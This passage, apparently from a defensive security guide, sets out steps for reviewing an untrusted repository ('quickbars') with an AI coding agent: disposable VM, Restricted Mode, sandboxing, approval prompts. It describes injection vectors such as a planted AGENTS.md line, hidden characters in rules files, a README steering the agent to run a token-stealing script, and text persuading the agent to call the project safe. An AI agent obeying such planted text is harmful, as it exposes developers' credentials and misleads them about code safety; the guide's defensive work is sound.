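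Model training still belongs in the table because it requires no effort from the developer and reduces the number of attacks that reach the sandbox. It does not stop a task or hook that runs without the model. Classifier review adds another check on what the agent proposes, subject to the error rates its vendors have published.

### Reviewing a stranger's repository today

Suppose a developer has to decide this afternoon whether to use `quickbars`. These steps combine the strongest defences:

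1. Read the repository on the code host's website, which runs none of its code on the developer's machine. GitHub also marks hidden characters there. If this answers the question, stop.
2. Create a disposable virtual machine with an up-to-date editor and no cloud tokens, SSH keys or saved passwords. Share no folders with it, and clone the repository inside it.
3. Open the folder in Restricted Mode. In Cursor, turn on Workspace Trust first. Read the files in `.vscode`, `.cursor` and `.claude`, along with `.mcp.json` and any script they call.
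4. Read the rules files in an editor that displays invisible characters. Then delete them, and delete any configuration that the review doesn't need.
5. If the agent's help is worth the risk, sign in with a separate login that has a low spending limit. Grant trust and start a new session with approval prompts and the sandbox on. Limit file access to the project, and block network access for the agent's commands.
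6. Ask the agent to explain the code, and check its important claims against the files. Run the tests only inside the sandbox.
7. Copy out written notes, not the folder. Revoke the login and delete the virtual machine.

In `quickbars`, the automatic task never starts, and the planted line in `AGENTS.md` is gone before the agent loads anything. If a README still leads the agent to run the diagnostic script, the script finds no cloud tokens and cannot contact the attacker's server.

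Most of the work is in the second step, and the developer can save a clean copy of the virtual machine to reuse. Someone who only needs to read the code can skip that step and stay in Restricted Mode on their own computer, as long as they never grant trust.

An attacker might still steal the temporary login or exploit a flaw in the virtual machine. Text in the repository might also persuade the agent to call the project safe, so the developer has to check the agent's claims. A more ordinary danger is that the library contains a function that neither the developer nor the agent recognises as harmful. If the developer then adds `quickbars` to a product, that function runs with the product's access, and none of the editor's safeguards apply.
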